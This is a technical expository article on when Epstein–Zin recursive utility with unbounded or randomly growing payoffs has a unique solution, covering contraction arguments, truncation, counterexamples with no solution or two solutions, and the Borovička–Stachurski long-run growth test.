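# When recursive utility with unbounded payoffs is well defined, and what follows for long-horizon AI objectives

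## What recursive utility is and when it counts as well defined

Recursive utility defines the value of a stream of payoffs by an equation that combines today's payoff with the risk-adjusted value of the stream from tomorrow on. Economists, who call the payoffs consumption, use it to study saving, asset prices and attitudes to uncertainty about long-run growth. They usually let the stream run forever, so there is no final period to work back from, and the equation may have no solution or more than one. It is especially hard to guarantee exactly one solution when payoffs can grow without bound.

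### From a discounted sum to a one-step equation

Take an agent that receives a positive payoff C_t in each period t. The traditional model converts each payoff into a per-period utility, U_t = u(C_t), and adds these up with declining weights. The value of the stream from period t onward, its continuation value V_t, is

V_t = E_t[U_t + βU_{t+1} + β²U_{t+2} + …].

E_t stands for the expectation given what the agent knows at t. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. Every term after the first contains a β. Take it outside, and what remains is the same sum started one period later, so

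V_t = U_t + βE_t V_{t+1}.

Unlike the sum, this equation doesn't determine V_t uniquely. If V_t solves it, so does V_t + Aβ^(−t) for any constant A, because the extra term grows by a factor of 1/β each period and discounting by β cancels that growth. This is harmless in the additive model, where computing the sum identifies the right solution. Recursive utility keeps the one-step equation but in general has no equivalent sum to compute.

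### Why economists gave up the sum

The usual choice for u is the power function C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures risk aversion. An agent with γ = 2 values an even chance of 50 or 150 the same as a sure 75, and an agent with γ = 10 values it the same as a sure 54. This sure amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent.

But γ also fixes how willingly the agent trades payoff today for payoff later, which economists measure by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. If each unit of payoff given up today yields 1 percent more payoff tomorrow than before, the agent raises the ratio of tomorrow's payoff to today's by about ψ percent. In the additive model ψ equals 1/γ, so the agent with γ = 10 must have an elasticity of 0.1. There is no obvious reason why someone who hates gambles should also be that reluctant to wait for a larger payoff. *Asset Pricing with Stochastic Differential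 Utility* (Duffie and Epstein, 1992), which extends recursive utility to continuous time, criticizes the additive form for confounding attitudes toward risk with attitudes toward waiting.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from postulates about how an agent ranks infinite programmes of consumption without risk. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, restate the core of his theory as three conditions: preferences over the future do not depend on past consumption, preferences over today's goods do not depend on future consumption, and preferences are the same at every date. Together, these conditions let one write value as a function of current per-period utility and the value of everything after, and that function need not be a sum. Koopmans also postulated a best and a worst programme. An agent that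 always wants more, and whose payoffs have no upper bound, has no best programme, so his theory did not cover the unbounded case.

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, brought in risk, with axioms for an agent that cares when uncertainty resolves as well as how. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, then built a class of preferences that separates risk aversion from substitution over time. Its best-known member is

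V_t = [(1−β)C_t^(1−1/ψ) + β(E_t V_{t+1}^(1−γ))^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ))]^(1/(1−1/ψ)),

for γ and ψ different from 1. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The agent first reduces tomorrow's uncertain value to its certainty equivalent, (E_t V_{t+1}^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)), which involves only γ. It then averages that sure amount with today's payoff, using weights β and 1−β and a curvature that involves only ψ. The weights put value in the same units as the payoff: as Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005), in *Recursive Preferences*, point out for the version without risk, a constant stream of c has value c.

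Suppose today's payoff is 100, tomorrow's value is 50 or 150 with equal chances, and β is 0.9. With γ = 2 and ψ = 2, today's value is 77.3. Cutting ψ to 0.5 lowers it only to 76.9. Raising γ to 10 while leaving ψ at 2 lowers it to 58.0.

The ratio θ = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ) measures how far an agent departs from the additive model. At θ = 1, risk aversion is the inverse of the elasticity, as in the additive model, and V_t^(1−γ) obeys the additive recursion. Asset-pricing models use values of θ far from 1. For example, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities* (Borovička and Stachurski, 2019) examines a calibration with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, which gives θ = −27.

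A drawback of this separation is that whenever γ exceeds 1/ψ, the agent prefers risk to be resolved early, even if it cannot use the information. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, review the evidence against this feature. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) calculated that the consumer in one leading asset-pricing model would give up about 30 percent of lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early. In an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer (2022), roughly 40 percent of subjects were indifferent to timing, and the premia that subjects were willing to pay correlated negatively with the premia that the model predicted from their measured preferences.

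Discounting the certainty equivalent of each future date's payoff, as seen from today, would avoid the problem, but an agent that did this would generally want to abandon its own plans as time passes. Kubler and colleagues find that the standard models cannot combine consistency over time, full separation of time and risk preferences, and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. The Epstein–Zin recursion keeps consistency over time, which makes it usable for planning.

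### Dividing out the level of payoffs

A value that grows along with the payoff is awkward to solve for. The Epstein–Zin recursion scales, in that doubling every payoff doubles the value, so one can divide through by C_t. Write w_t for the ratio V_t/C_t and g_{t+1} for log payoff growth, log(C_{t+1}/C_t). Since V_{t+1}/C_t equals w_{t+1}exp(g_{t+1}), the recursion becomes

w_t = [(1−β) + β(E_t[(w_{t+1}exp(g_{t+1}))^(1−γ)])^(1/θ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

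The level of the payoff has disappeared and only its growth remains. Borovička and Stachurski go one step further and solve for G_t = w_t^(1−γ), which satisfies

G_t = {1−β + β(E_t[G_{t+1}exp((1−γ)g_{t+1})])^(1/θ)}^θ.

The gain is that the unknown now enters the expectation linearly, with all the curvature in a single function applied afterwards.

Unit elasticity, ψ = 1, needs separate treatment because the exponents above break down. In the limit the weighted average turns into a product:

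V_t = C_t^(1−β)(E_t V_{t+1}^(1−γ))^(β/(1−γ)).

Divide by C_t, take logs and multiply by 1−γ. With v_t = (1−γ)log(V_t/C_t), the result is

v_t = β log E_t exp(v_{t+1} + (1−γ)g_{t+1}).

When γ is above 1, a larger v_t means a lower value. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (Christensen, 2020) studies this log form with a general constant in place of 1−γ and growth in per-period utility in place of g. That version also describes "robust" preferences, the preferences of an agent that fears its probability model is wrong.

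Most of the difficulty at unit elasticity comes from the exponential inside the expectation. If v_{t+1} + (1−γ)g_{t+1} takes very large values even slightly too often, the expectation is infinite and the right-hand side is not well defined.

### Fixed points

The natural way to study such equations is to treat the right-hand side as an operator T. It takes any candidate for the value process and returns the value that the agent would assign today if the candidate were correct about tomorrow. A recursive utility is by definition a fixed point of T, meaning a candidate that T returns unchanged.

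Existence means that T has a finite fixed point, and uniqueness means that it has at most one. Convergence means that applying T repeatedly to an initial guess leads to the fixed point. Applying T n times gives the value of a plan that runs for n periods and ends with the guess as a terminal prize. If every guess leads to the same limit, the effect of the terminal prize vanishes as its date moves further into the future, as one would hope for an agent that discounts.

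With additive utility and bounded payoffs, all three follow from the fact that if two guesses differ by at most d, their images under T differ by at most βd. Applying T repeatedly therefore brings every guess towards the same point. *Do Not Blame Bellman* (Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis, 2024) notes that Epstein–Zin preferences do not in general have this property. For example, suppose today's payoff is 100, β = 0.9, ψ = 2, and tomorrow's value is certain. If tomorrow's value rises from 1 to 2, today's value rises from 3.6 to 5.2, so a difference of 1 grows to nearly 1.6.

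If the recursion has no solution, it assigns no value to the stream, so the agent has no ranking of plans. Borovička and Stachurski call such a representation "vacuous". The problem with multiple solutions is harder to see because each one looks like a valid value. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, warn that multiple solutions can make welfare rankings ambiguous and leave asset prices undetermined.

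Bloise and colleagues give a small example in which a recursion has two solutions that imply different optimal choices. An agent holds a stock x between 0 and 1, consumes an amount z and keeps the rest. The recursion sets the value v(x) equal to the smaller of x and δz + v(x−z), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses z to maximise it. One solution is v(x) = δx, under which every choice of z is equally good. Another is v(x) = x, under which the agent should never consume anything. Bloise and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a planning problem has multiple values only because the recursion itself admits several utilities. They therefore attribute the multiplicity to an ambiguous objective rather than to the optimisation. Everything in the example is bounded, so bounding payoffs does not by itself prevent this ambiguity.

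Christensen shows that these failures occur not only in toy problems but also in two models of consumption growth from the macro-finance literature, one of them slightly simplified. The log form has no solution with a finite mean in the first model and two solutions in the second. Restricting the state variables (quantities that govern future growth, such as current volatility or disaster risk) to a bounded set gives each model exactly one bounded solution, however large the set.

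### A constant payoff with infinitely many values

Montrucchio and Stanca show how little it takes for uniqueness to fail. Let the payoff be 1 in every period, with no risk. The obvious value is V_t = 1, and it does solve the Epstein–Zin recursion. To find the others, write Y_t for V_t^(1−1/ψ). The recursion becomes Y_t = (1−β) + βY_{t+1}, or, after subtracting 1 from both sides,

Y_t − 1 = β(Y_{t+1} − 1).

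Any gap between Y and 1 therefore has to grow by a factor of 1/β each period, and nothing else constrains it. So for every A > 0,

V_t = [1 + Aβ^(−t)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

is a solution too. (A negative A would eventually make the bracket negative.) These are the same extra terms that the additive equation let in at the outset, except that here one has only the recursion to go on.

With β = 0.9, ψ = 2 and A = 0.1, the value starts at 1.21 and rises to 1.66 after ten periods and 416 after fifty, even though the agent receives 1 every period. With ψ = 0.5 and the same A, the value starts at 0.91 and falls to 0.05 by period fifty. In both cases, each value satisfies the recursion given the next period's value. The high values in the first case depend on still higher values later, although the payoff never rises above 1.

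Montrucchio and Stanca exclude such solutions by considering only value processes that stay between two fixed positive multiples of the payoff. In that class, V_t = 1 is the only solution. Multiple solutions also exist under unit elasticity, where if V_t is a solution, so is λ^(β^(−t))V_t for every λ between 0 and 1. Uniqueness therefore always means uniqueness within a class, and a recursion is well posed in a class when that class contains exactly one finite fixed point.

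Whether the solution is unique depends on the class of solutions admitted. A common choice is to admit only solutions in which the ratio V_t/C_t depends on the current state and not on the date. This rules out the terms in β^(−t), but not the two solutions in Christensen's second model, which are both functions of the state. That model requires a narrower class or a criterion for choosing between the two.

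### Unbounded levels and unbounded growth

A payoff can be unbounded even if its growth rate is bounded. One that rises by exactly 2 percent every period eventually passes any ceiling, but its growth rate stays constant. With β = 0.96 and ψ = 2, its value in the class that Montrucchio and Stanca use is 1.73 times the current payoff at every date. The ratio form handles this case easily because it doesn't depend on the payoff's level.

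Payoff growth is unbounded when the ratio of one period's payoff to the previous period's has no upper limit. This happens if log growth in each period is normally distributed, because the payoff can then multiply by any factor in a single step. Growth can also be unbounded when the payoffs themselves are bounded. If a new payoff is drawn each period from the interval between 0 and 1, it never exceeds 1, but today's payoff can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio of tomorrow's payoff to today's can be arbitrarily large.

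Early existence results, including Epstein and Zin's, assume a finite bound on growth. Borovička and Stachurski point out that many recent models of consumption violate this assumption. Growth can be unbounded even when the set of states is bounded, because growth in their framework depends on a fresh shock as well as on the state. In one of their applications, the economy switches between two states, and growth is unbounded because the shock is normally distributed.

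## Bounding payoffs or their growth

The oldest way to guarantee that a recursion is well posed is to put a known bound on payoffs or their growth. A short proof then shows that a solution exists and is unique, and it gives a way to compute the solution and estimate the error in any approximation. The assumption also looks harmless, since anything we can measure or store in a computer is finite.

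### The contraction argument

Lucas and Stokey (1984) took as given an aggregator W, the function that combines today's payoff with the value of what follows, and asked when it determines a utility. Becker and Rincón-Zapatero (2022), in *Recursive Utility for Thompson Aggregators*, trace Lucas and Stokey's proof to two conditions due to the mathematician David Blackwell. Both concern the operator T, which uses W to turn one candidate utility function into another. Monotonicity requires that if one candidate is at least as high as another everywhere, it remains so after T is applied to both. Discounting requires that adding a positive constant k to a candidate raises the result by at most βk, for some β below 1.

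Suppose U and V are bounded candidates, and let d be the largest gap between them. Then U is at most V + d everywhere. By monotonicity TU is at most T(V + d), and by discounting T(V + d) is at most TV + βd. Swapping U and V shows that TV is at most TU + βd. So the gap between TU and TV is at most βd.

T has at most one fixed point. If there were two, a distance d apart, applying T would leave both unchanged, so d ≤ βd, and d must be zero because β < 1. To show that a fixed point exists, suppose we start from any bounded guess and apply T repeatedly. If the first application moves the guess by e, the second moves it by at most βe, the third by at most β²e, and so on. These moves add up to at most e/(1−β), so the guesses converge to a limit, which T leaves unchanged. With β = 0.9, fifty applications reduce the distance from the solution to at most about half a percent of its initial value.

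The argument works only if d is finite. The extra solutions V_t + Aβ^(−t) of the additive equation are also fixed points of T, but each is infinitely far from the true solution, so none is in the class of bounded candidates.

The log form at unit elasticity satisfies the discounting condition with equality, because adding k to v_{t+1} multiplies the exponential by e^k, which adds k to its log and βk to the result. If the growth term is also bounded, there is exactly one bounded solution.

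### Why other Epstein–Zin preferences fail the discounting condition

At other elasticities T is still monotone, but it need not discount. If tomorrow's value is a sure amount y, the Epstein–Zin aggregator W has slope β(W/y)^(1/ψ) in y. This slope exceeds 1 when y is small relative to today's payoff, so a small increase in y then raises today's value by more than the increase itself. As y approaches zero, the slope rises without limit if ψ = 2 and approaches 1/β if ψ = 0.5.

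A change of variable helps only in part. Y_t = V_t^(1−1/ψ) satisfies

Y_t = (1−β)C_t^(1−1/ψ) + β(E_t Y_{t+1}^θ)^(1/θ),

and without risk its slope in Y_{t+1} is just β. With risk, the discounting condition still holds when θ is at least 1, but not at θ = −27, the value in the asset-pricing calibration above. If Y_{t+1} is 1 or 3 with equal chances, the term (E_t Y_{t+1}^θ)^(1/θ) is 1.026. Adding 1 to both outcomes doubles it to 2.052, a rise of more than 1, and the calibration's discount factor of 0.998 is too close to 1 to undo the excess.

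### Letting payoffs grow

Epstein and Zin put the bound on growth instead of on the payoff. Suppose C_{t+1} never exceeds B times C_t. Their theorem, as Borovička and Stachurski restate it, guarantees a solution if ψ > 1 and βB^(1−1/ψ) < 1. The ratio form shows where the condition comes from. If the ratio of value to payoff is at most w̄ tomorrow, it is also at most w̄ today provided that

(1−β) + β(Bw̄)^(1−1/ψ) ≤ w̄^(1−1/ψ).

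A finite w̄ satisfies this exactly when βB^(1−1/ψ) is below 1. With β = 0.96 and ψ = 2, payoffs may grow by up to about 8.5 percent a period.

Boyd (1990) kept the contraction argument but changed how it measures distance. His weighted norm divides the gap between two candidates by a weight function before taking the maximum, so the gap may grow without limit as long as it grows no faster than the weight. Take an additive recursion in which the payoff x grows by at most a factor B each period, and let the weight be x itself. If two candidates differ by at most dx today, they differ by at most dBx tomorrow, and discounting reduces this to βBdx. T therefore changes the bound on the weighted gap from d to βBd, which makes it a contraction if βB < 1. With less convenient aggregators or shocks, one has to find a weight whose growth discounting can more than offset, and Christensen notes that this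 isn't always easy.

*Recursive utility with unbounded aggregators* (Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero) replaces the single weight with a sequence of ever larger compact sets K_1, K_2 and so on, which together cover the set of payoff streams. It measures the distance between two candidate utilities on each set separately. These distances are finite because a continuous function is bounded on a compact set. When payoffs are bounded, tomorrow's stream stays in the same set as today's. T then shrinks the distance on every set, and exactly one continuous utility is a solution.

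When payoffs grow, a stream in K_j today may be in K_{j+1} tomorrow. The distance on K_j after applying T is then at most β times the distance on K_{j+1} before. If the distance on each K_j is multiplied by c^j and the results are summed, T multiplies the total by at most β/c, so the total shrinks if it is finite and c > β. Such a c exists if βR < 1, where R is the rate at which the per-period terms grow from one set to the next. Uniqueness then holds only among candidates within a certain distance of the initial guess. Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero regard some joint restriction on growth and discounting as unavoidable, whatever the technique. Their theorems cover streams without risk and require a bound on the slope of the aggregator. Epstein–Zin preferences with ψ > 1 violate that bound if future values can be arbitrarily small.

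### Shrinking ratios instead of differences

Marinacci and Montrucchio (2010) handle slopes above 1 by comparing values by their ratio instead of their difference. In the example where tomorrow's value rises from 1 to 2 and today's from 3.6 to 5.2, the difference grows from 1 to 1.6, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4. The ratio falls because the aggregator is concave in future value and today's payoff is worth something by itself.

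Suppose U and V are both fixed points of a monotone, concave T, and each lies between two positive multiples of the other. Let k be the largest number for which U ≥ kV everywhere, and suppose k is below 1. Then

U = TU ≥ T(kV) ≥ kTV + (1−k)T0 = kV + (1−k)T0,

where T0 is the value today if everything after today is worthless. If T0 is at least some fixed fraction of V, then U exceeds kV by a fixed fraction of V, and k was not the largest such number after all. So U ≥ V, and swapping the two gives V ≥ U.

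The argument depends on T0 being at least a fixed fraction of V, which can fail if payoffs dwindle. Becker and Rincón-Zapatero discuss an aggregator from Bloise and Vailakis (2018), one version of which is

V_t = C_t + min{V_{t+1}, 2 + 0.9V_{t+1}}.

Let payoffs be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Then V_t = 2C_t + K is a solution for every K from 0 to 19, so the same stream can have any value from 2 to 21. To exclude such cases, Becker and Rincón-Zapatero prove uniqueness for streams that stay between two positive constants. Marinacci and Montrucchio let payoffs grow over time, but only within a bound that holds with probability one. Bloise and colleagues call this line of work promising but object that the restrictions it needs near the boundary are unnatural in many applications.

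Montrucchio and Stanca add that methods based on finding a suitable distance typically need a bound on payoffs at every date, which normally distributed shocks violate.

### Truncating the model

The practical response to unbounded payoffs is to truncate the shocks or state variables, restricting them to a bounded set. Anyone who solves such a model numerically does this anyway, because a computer works with a finite range of numbers and often a coarse grid.

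Borovička and Stachurski truncate the shocks in the consumption model of Schorfheide, Song and Yaron (2018), in which the volatility of growth varies randomly. They find that moving the cutoff beyond three standard deviations makes almost no difference to their test of long-run growth. About 99.7 percent of normal draws lie within that range, so the rest seem unlikely to matter.

Yet truncation changes the number of solutions in both of Christensen's models. Without it, one model has no solution and the other has two. Both use the log form at unit elasticity. In what follows, α = 1−γ.

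### A model with no solution

The first example simplifies the Schorfheide–Song–Yaron model by dropping a slow-moving component of average growth. What remains is

g_{t+1} = ν_g + exp(h_t)η_{t+1}, h_{t+1} = ν_h + ρh_t + σε_{t+1},

where η and ε are independent standard normal shocks and ρ is between −1 and 1. The state h is the log of volatility, so volatility itself is log-normal. Given h, growth is normal, and the expectation of exp(αg_{t+1}) is exp(αν_g + ½α²e^(2h)). The recursion becomes

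v(h) = a + be^(2h) + β log E[exp(v(h_{t+1})) | h_t = h],

with a = αβν_g and b = ½α²β. Unless γ = 1, b is positive.

Christensen proves by contradiction that no solution has a finite mean. Suppose v is a solution with a finite mean. Since log E[exp(v)] is at least E[v], replacing β log E[exp(v)] with βE[v] can only lower the right-hand side of the recursion. The resulting recursion is additive and has one solution with a finite mean, a discounted sum of the terms a + be^(2h). That solution lies below v and is at least a/(1−β) + be^(2h), so v(h) must also be at least that large for every h.

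Substituting this lower bound into the original recursion puts the expectation of exp(be^(2h_{t+1})) on the right-hand side, where h_{t+1} is normal. The normal density falls off like exp(−h²), which is too slow to offset the double-exponential growth of exp(be^(2h)). The expectation is therefore infinite at every h, and so is v. For an agent with γ above 1, an infinite v corresponds to a value of zero.

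If h must stay between −H and H, be^(2h) is at most be^(2H). Then T maps bounded functions to bounded functions, Blackwell's conditions hold, and there is exactly one bounded solution for each H. But the lower bound still applies, so the truncated v at any given h rises without limit as H grows, and the computed value depends on the choice of H.

A simulation would be unlikely to reveal this. With γ = 8.89 and the volatility parameters that Borovička and Stachurski use, the term exp(be^(2h)) starts to grow faster than the long-run density of h shrinks only when h is more than six standard deviations above its mean. They set ψ to 1.97, so the non-existence result doesn't contradict theirs. But it shows that a numerical answer can be steady when h is truncated at three standard deviations, even though the untruncated model has no solution.

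### A model with two solutions

The second example is the disaster model of Wachter (2013) and Bidder and Smith (2018). Growth has a constant mean ν_g and a normal shock with standard deviation σ, and occasional disasters also reduce it. The number of disasters in a period is a Poisson variable with mean λ_t, the disaster intensity. Each disaster changes log payoff by a normal amount with negative mean μ and variance s². Intensity varies persistently over time and has a gamma distribution in the long run. The recursion is now

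v(λ) = a + bλ + β log E[exp(v(λ_{t+1})) | λ_t = λ],

with a = αβν_g + ½α²βσ² and b = β(exp(αμ + ½α²s²) − 1).

Try an affine solution, v(λ) = k + mλ. For this intensity process,

log E[exp(mλ_{t+1}) | λ_t = λ] = φmλ/(1−cm) − δ log(1−cm),

where φ governs persistence, c the scale of the shocks and δ the shape of the distribution. The expectation is finite only if cm < 1, because a gamma distribution's tail falls off no faster than an exponential. Matching the coefficients on λ gives

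m = b + βφm/(1−cm), or cm² − (1 + cb − βφ)m + b = 0.

This quadratic has two real roots if (1 + cb − βφ)² exceeds 4cb. Each root m satisfies cm < 1 and gives a constant k = [a − βδ log(1−cm)]/(1−β), so there are two finite solutions. Christensen notes that the inequality holds for Bidder and Smith's parameters.

With c = 1, b = 0.04 and βφ = 0.5, the roots are 0.089 and 0.451. Applying T to an affine guess with slope m gives another affine guess with slope b + βφm/(1−cm). Starting from 0, the slope rises towards 0.089, and starting from 0.44, it falls towards 0.089. Starting from 0.46, it climbs slowly at first and passes 1 at the seventh step, so the next expectation is infinite. In general, iteration converges to the smaller root from any slope below the larger one, stays at the larger root only if it starts exactly there, and diverges from any slope above it.

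The larger root sustains itself. If tomorrow's v is very sensitive to intensity, the exponential gives great weight to high-intensity outcomes, and this makes today's v equally sensitive. (At other elasticities, Montrucchio and Stanca find at most one solution whose ratio to the payoff depends only on the state.)

Truncating λ to the range from 0 to H again leaves exactly one bounded solution, and iteration reaches it from every bounded guess. The discounting condition holds with or without truncation, since adding a constant k to v raises Tv by exactly βk in both cases. Without truncation, the contraction proof fails at its first step, which requires a finite distance d between the two solutions. Their slopes differ, so the gap between them grows without limit as λ rises.

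### Bounds that hold on every path

In these examples, truncation makes a recursion look better behaved than it is. Borovička and Stachurski criticize bounds that hold with probability one for the opposite reason, that they exclude well-behaved recursions. Such a bound restricts growth along every possible path, including very unlikely ones, whereas the recursion averages over paths.

Epstein and Zin's condition is severe under their parameters for the Schorfheide–Song–Yaron model. With β = 0.999 and ψ = 1.97, it requires that consumption never grow by more than about 0.2 percent in a month. Average monthly growth in the model is 0.16 percent, and the shock to growth has a standard deviation of 0.35 percent when volatility is at its typical level. Satisfying the condition would require truncating the shock at about an eighth of a standard deviation above its mean.

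Requiring a contraction in a single step can be too strict in the same way. Alvarez and Jermann (2005) study payoffs of the form C_t = τ^t X_t, where τ is a constant trend and X_t is drawn independently each period from a bounded positive range. Let β = 0.96, ψ = 2, γ = 2 and τ = 1.02, and let X_t be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances. Their condition requires 0.96 × (1.02 × 0.75/0.5)^(1/2) to be below 1, where 0.75 is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's draw and 0.5 is the worst draw today. It fails, because the value is 1.19. Borovička and Stachurski show that a unique solution exists whenever βτ^(1−1/ψ) is below 1, and here it is 0.97. The draw can triple from one period to the next but not twice in a row, so only the trend compounds.

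## Testing the long-run growth rate

Borovička and Stachurski extend the trend condition from Alvarez and Jermann's example to payoffs whose growth is random and persistent. For Epstein–Zin preferences with ψ ≠ 1, they show that whether utility exists depends on a single number that measures the risk-adjusted long-run growth of payoffs relative to discounting.

### Payoffs that grow at a constant rate

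Suppose the payoff grows by a factor M every period, without risk. If the ratio w = V/C doesn't depend on the date, the recursion becomes

w^(1−1/ψ) = (1−β) + Λw^(1−1/ψ), where Λ = βM^(1−1/ψ).

Substituting this equation into itself again and again gives

w^(1−1/ψ) = (1−β)(1 + Λ + Λ² + …).

Each term is the contribution of one more period, so Λ is the factor by which these contributions shrink from one period to the next. If Λ is below 1, the series has a finite sum and

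V/C = [(1−β)/(1−βM^(1−1/ψ))]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

If Λ is 1 or more, the series diverges and there is no solution. The table gives V/C for β = 0.95.

| Log growth per period | V/C with ψ = 2 | V/C with ψ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10% | 0.27 | none |
| −5% | 0.46 | 0.026 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 10% | about 1,500 | 2.8 |
| 15% | none | 3.6 |

With ψ = 2, the value rises steeply as growth approaches the limit. At 10.2 percent growth it is about 29,000 times the payoff, and from about 10.3 percent no finite value exists. Growth here is constant, so the process has no tails and meets any thin-tail condition. Thin tails alone therefore can't guarantee that a finite value exists when ψ differs from 1.

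With ψ = 0.5, fast growth doesn't make the series diverge, but shrinking payoffs can. The series diverges once log growth falls to about −5.1 percent. Because the exponent 1−1/ψ is now −1, w then goes to zero instead of infinity.

The reason is substitution over time. When ψ is above 1, a large payoff later makes up for a small one now. The value then has a positive lower bound, because today's payoff is worth something even if nothing follows, but it has no upper bound, and fast enough growth outweighs discounting. When ψ is below 1, a large payoff at one date does little to make up for a small one at another. With ψ = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the value cannot exceed 20 times today's payoff, however fast payoffs grow, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

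### Adjusting growth for risk

When growth is random, Borovička and Stachurski define M as

M = lim (E[(C_n/C_0)^(1−γ)])^(1/(n(1−γ))) as n → ∞.

The certainty equivalent of the payoff n periods ahead, relative to today's payoff, implies a growth factor per period. M is the limit of this factor as n grows. The test is still whether Λ = βM^(1−1/ψ) is below 1.

If log growth is normal and independent across periods, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then M = exp(μ + ½(1−γ)σ²), and the formula for V/C still holds. Risk lowers M when γ is above 1, which can make a finite value exist or prevent one from existing, depending on ψ. With β = 0.95, ψ = 2 and log growth of 10.3 percent, there is no finite value without risk. If log growth has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5 percent, and γ = 10, the value is about 86 times the payoff, even though growth is now unbounded. With ψ = 0.5 instead,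 a payoff with no trend in its log has a value equal to the payoff without risk, but with γ = 10 it has no value once the standard deviation of log growth exceeds about 10.7 percent.

Persistence matters because M depends on how risk accumulates. In a model of monthly consumption from Bansal and Yaron (2004), log growth is μ + X_t plus a normal shock with standard deviation σ_c. The slow-moving component follows X_{t+1} = ρX_t plus a normal shock with standard deviation σ. For this process

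M = exp(μ + ½(1−γ)(σ_c² + σ²/(1−ρ)²)).

Under Bansal and Yaron's parameters, with ρ = 0.979, the slow component accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance of monthly growth, but about 80 percent of the long-run variance that enters M, because a shock to X affects growth for years.

Transitory fluctuations, in contrast, have no effect on M. If the payoff equals a growing quantity multiplied by a factor that stays between two positive constants, M is the growth factor of that quantity. In many models of production, one can therefore apply the test from the growth of technology alone, without first solving for consumption.

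### The theorem

Borovička and Stachurski assume that a state variable X_t drives the persistent part of growth and ranges over a compact set (for numbers, a closed and bounded one). It must also be able to move eventually from any state to any other. The fresh shock to growth in each period may be unbounded. They look for a value whose ratio to the payoff is a function of the state, and work with G = (V/C)^(1−γ), which must be positive and have a finite mean. They prove that the following are equivalent:

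- Λ is below 1.
- A solution exists.
- Exactly one solution exists.
- Repeated application of the recursion converges from some starting guess.
- It converges to the unique solution from every starting guess.

So in this setting there is at most one solution, and if a computation converges, its limit is the value. "Converges" means that the iterations approach a mathematical limit, which is harder to establish than a small change between two successive iterations.

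The case of a single state gives the idea of the proof. There the recursion for G is

G = [1−β + β(M^(1−γ)G)^(1/θ)]^θ.

When θ is negative, as in most asset-pricing calibrations, the right-hand side plotted against G starts at zero with slope Λ^θ, bends downwards and levels off. If Λ is below 1, this initial slope is above 1 and the curve crosses the 45-degree line exactly once away from zero. If Λ is at least 1, the curve stays below the line and every iteration converges to zero. When γ is above 1, G = 0 corresponds to an infinite value.

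With many states, a monotone concave operator replaces the curve, and the long-run growth rate replaces the slope. When θ is between 0 and 1, the curve bends upwards instead. For that case, the 2017 version of Borovička and Stachurski uses a contraction argument in which distances need to shrink only after enough steps.

### M as an eigenvalue

When there are finitely many states, M can be computed from a matrix K. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j, multiplied by the expectation of exp((1−γ)g) for that move, where g is log payoff growth. Row i of K^n sums to the expectation of (C_n/C_0)^(1−γ) for an agent that starts in state i. For large n, this sum changes each period by a factor of r(K), the spectral radius of K, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Hence M = r(K)^(1/(1−γ)).

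Borovička and Stachurski apply this to a process from Johannes and colleagues (2016) that switches between two regimes. Log growth averages 0.7 percent in the good regime and 0.13 percent in the bad one, where it is also more volatile. With γ = 10, r(K) is 0.956 and M is 1.005. M stays the same if the agent can't observe the regime and has to infer it from past growth, because errors about the current regime don't affect growth in the distant future. The recursion is much harder to solve in this case, since the agent's beliefs move along a continuum.

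For a general state space, Hansen and Scheinkman (2012), in *Recursive Utility in a Markov Environment with Stochastic Growth*, had already connected existence to the eigenvalue problem

E[exp((1−γ)g_{t+1})e(X_{t+1}) | X_t = x] = exp(η)e(x).

Here e is a positive function of the state, and η is the log of the eigenvalue. Dividing both sides by exp(η)e(X_t) shows that the ratio exp((1−γ)g_{t+1})e(X_{t+1})/(exp(η)e(X_t)) has an expectation of 1, so multiplying the original probabilities by this ratio gives new probabilities. When γ is above 1, the new probabilities tend to put more weight on low growth.

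Rewriting the recursion under these probabilities and rescaling the unknown by a power of e removes the growth term. The result is a recursion for a payoff without a trend, with discount factor βexp(η/θ), which equals Λ because M = exp(η/(1−γ)). So Λ is the agent's effective discount factor once growth has been absorbed into the probabilities, and Hansen and Scheinkman's condition on the discount rate requires Λ to be below 1. The eigenvalue equation can have several positive solutions, and Hansen and Scheinkman use the one whose new probabilities converge to a stable long-run distribution.

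### What the test gives in applied models

For Bansal and Yaron's process with γ = 7.5, β = 0.998 and ψ = 1.5, Λ is 0.99815. It is close to 1 because a period is one month and β itself is close to 1, but risk-adjusted growth would have to rise from 0.045 percent a month to about 0.6 percent for Λ to reach 1.

The regime-switching process is much closer to the boundary. With the preference parameters that Johannes and colleagues use, β = 0.998 and ψ = 1.5, Borovička and Stachurski report Λ = 0.99567, so a unique solution exists. (The parameters they list actually give 0.99967, which is also below 1.) When they combine the same process with the slightly greater patience and higher elasticity of Schorfheide, Song and Yaron, β = 0.999 and ψ = 1.97, Λ rises to 1.00147 and no solution exists. Whether a payoff process has a well-defined value therefore depends on the preferences used to evaluate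 it.

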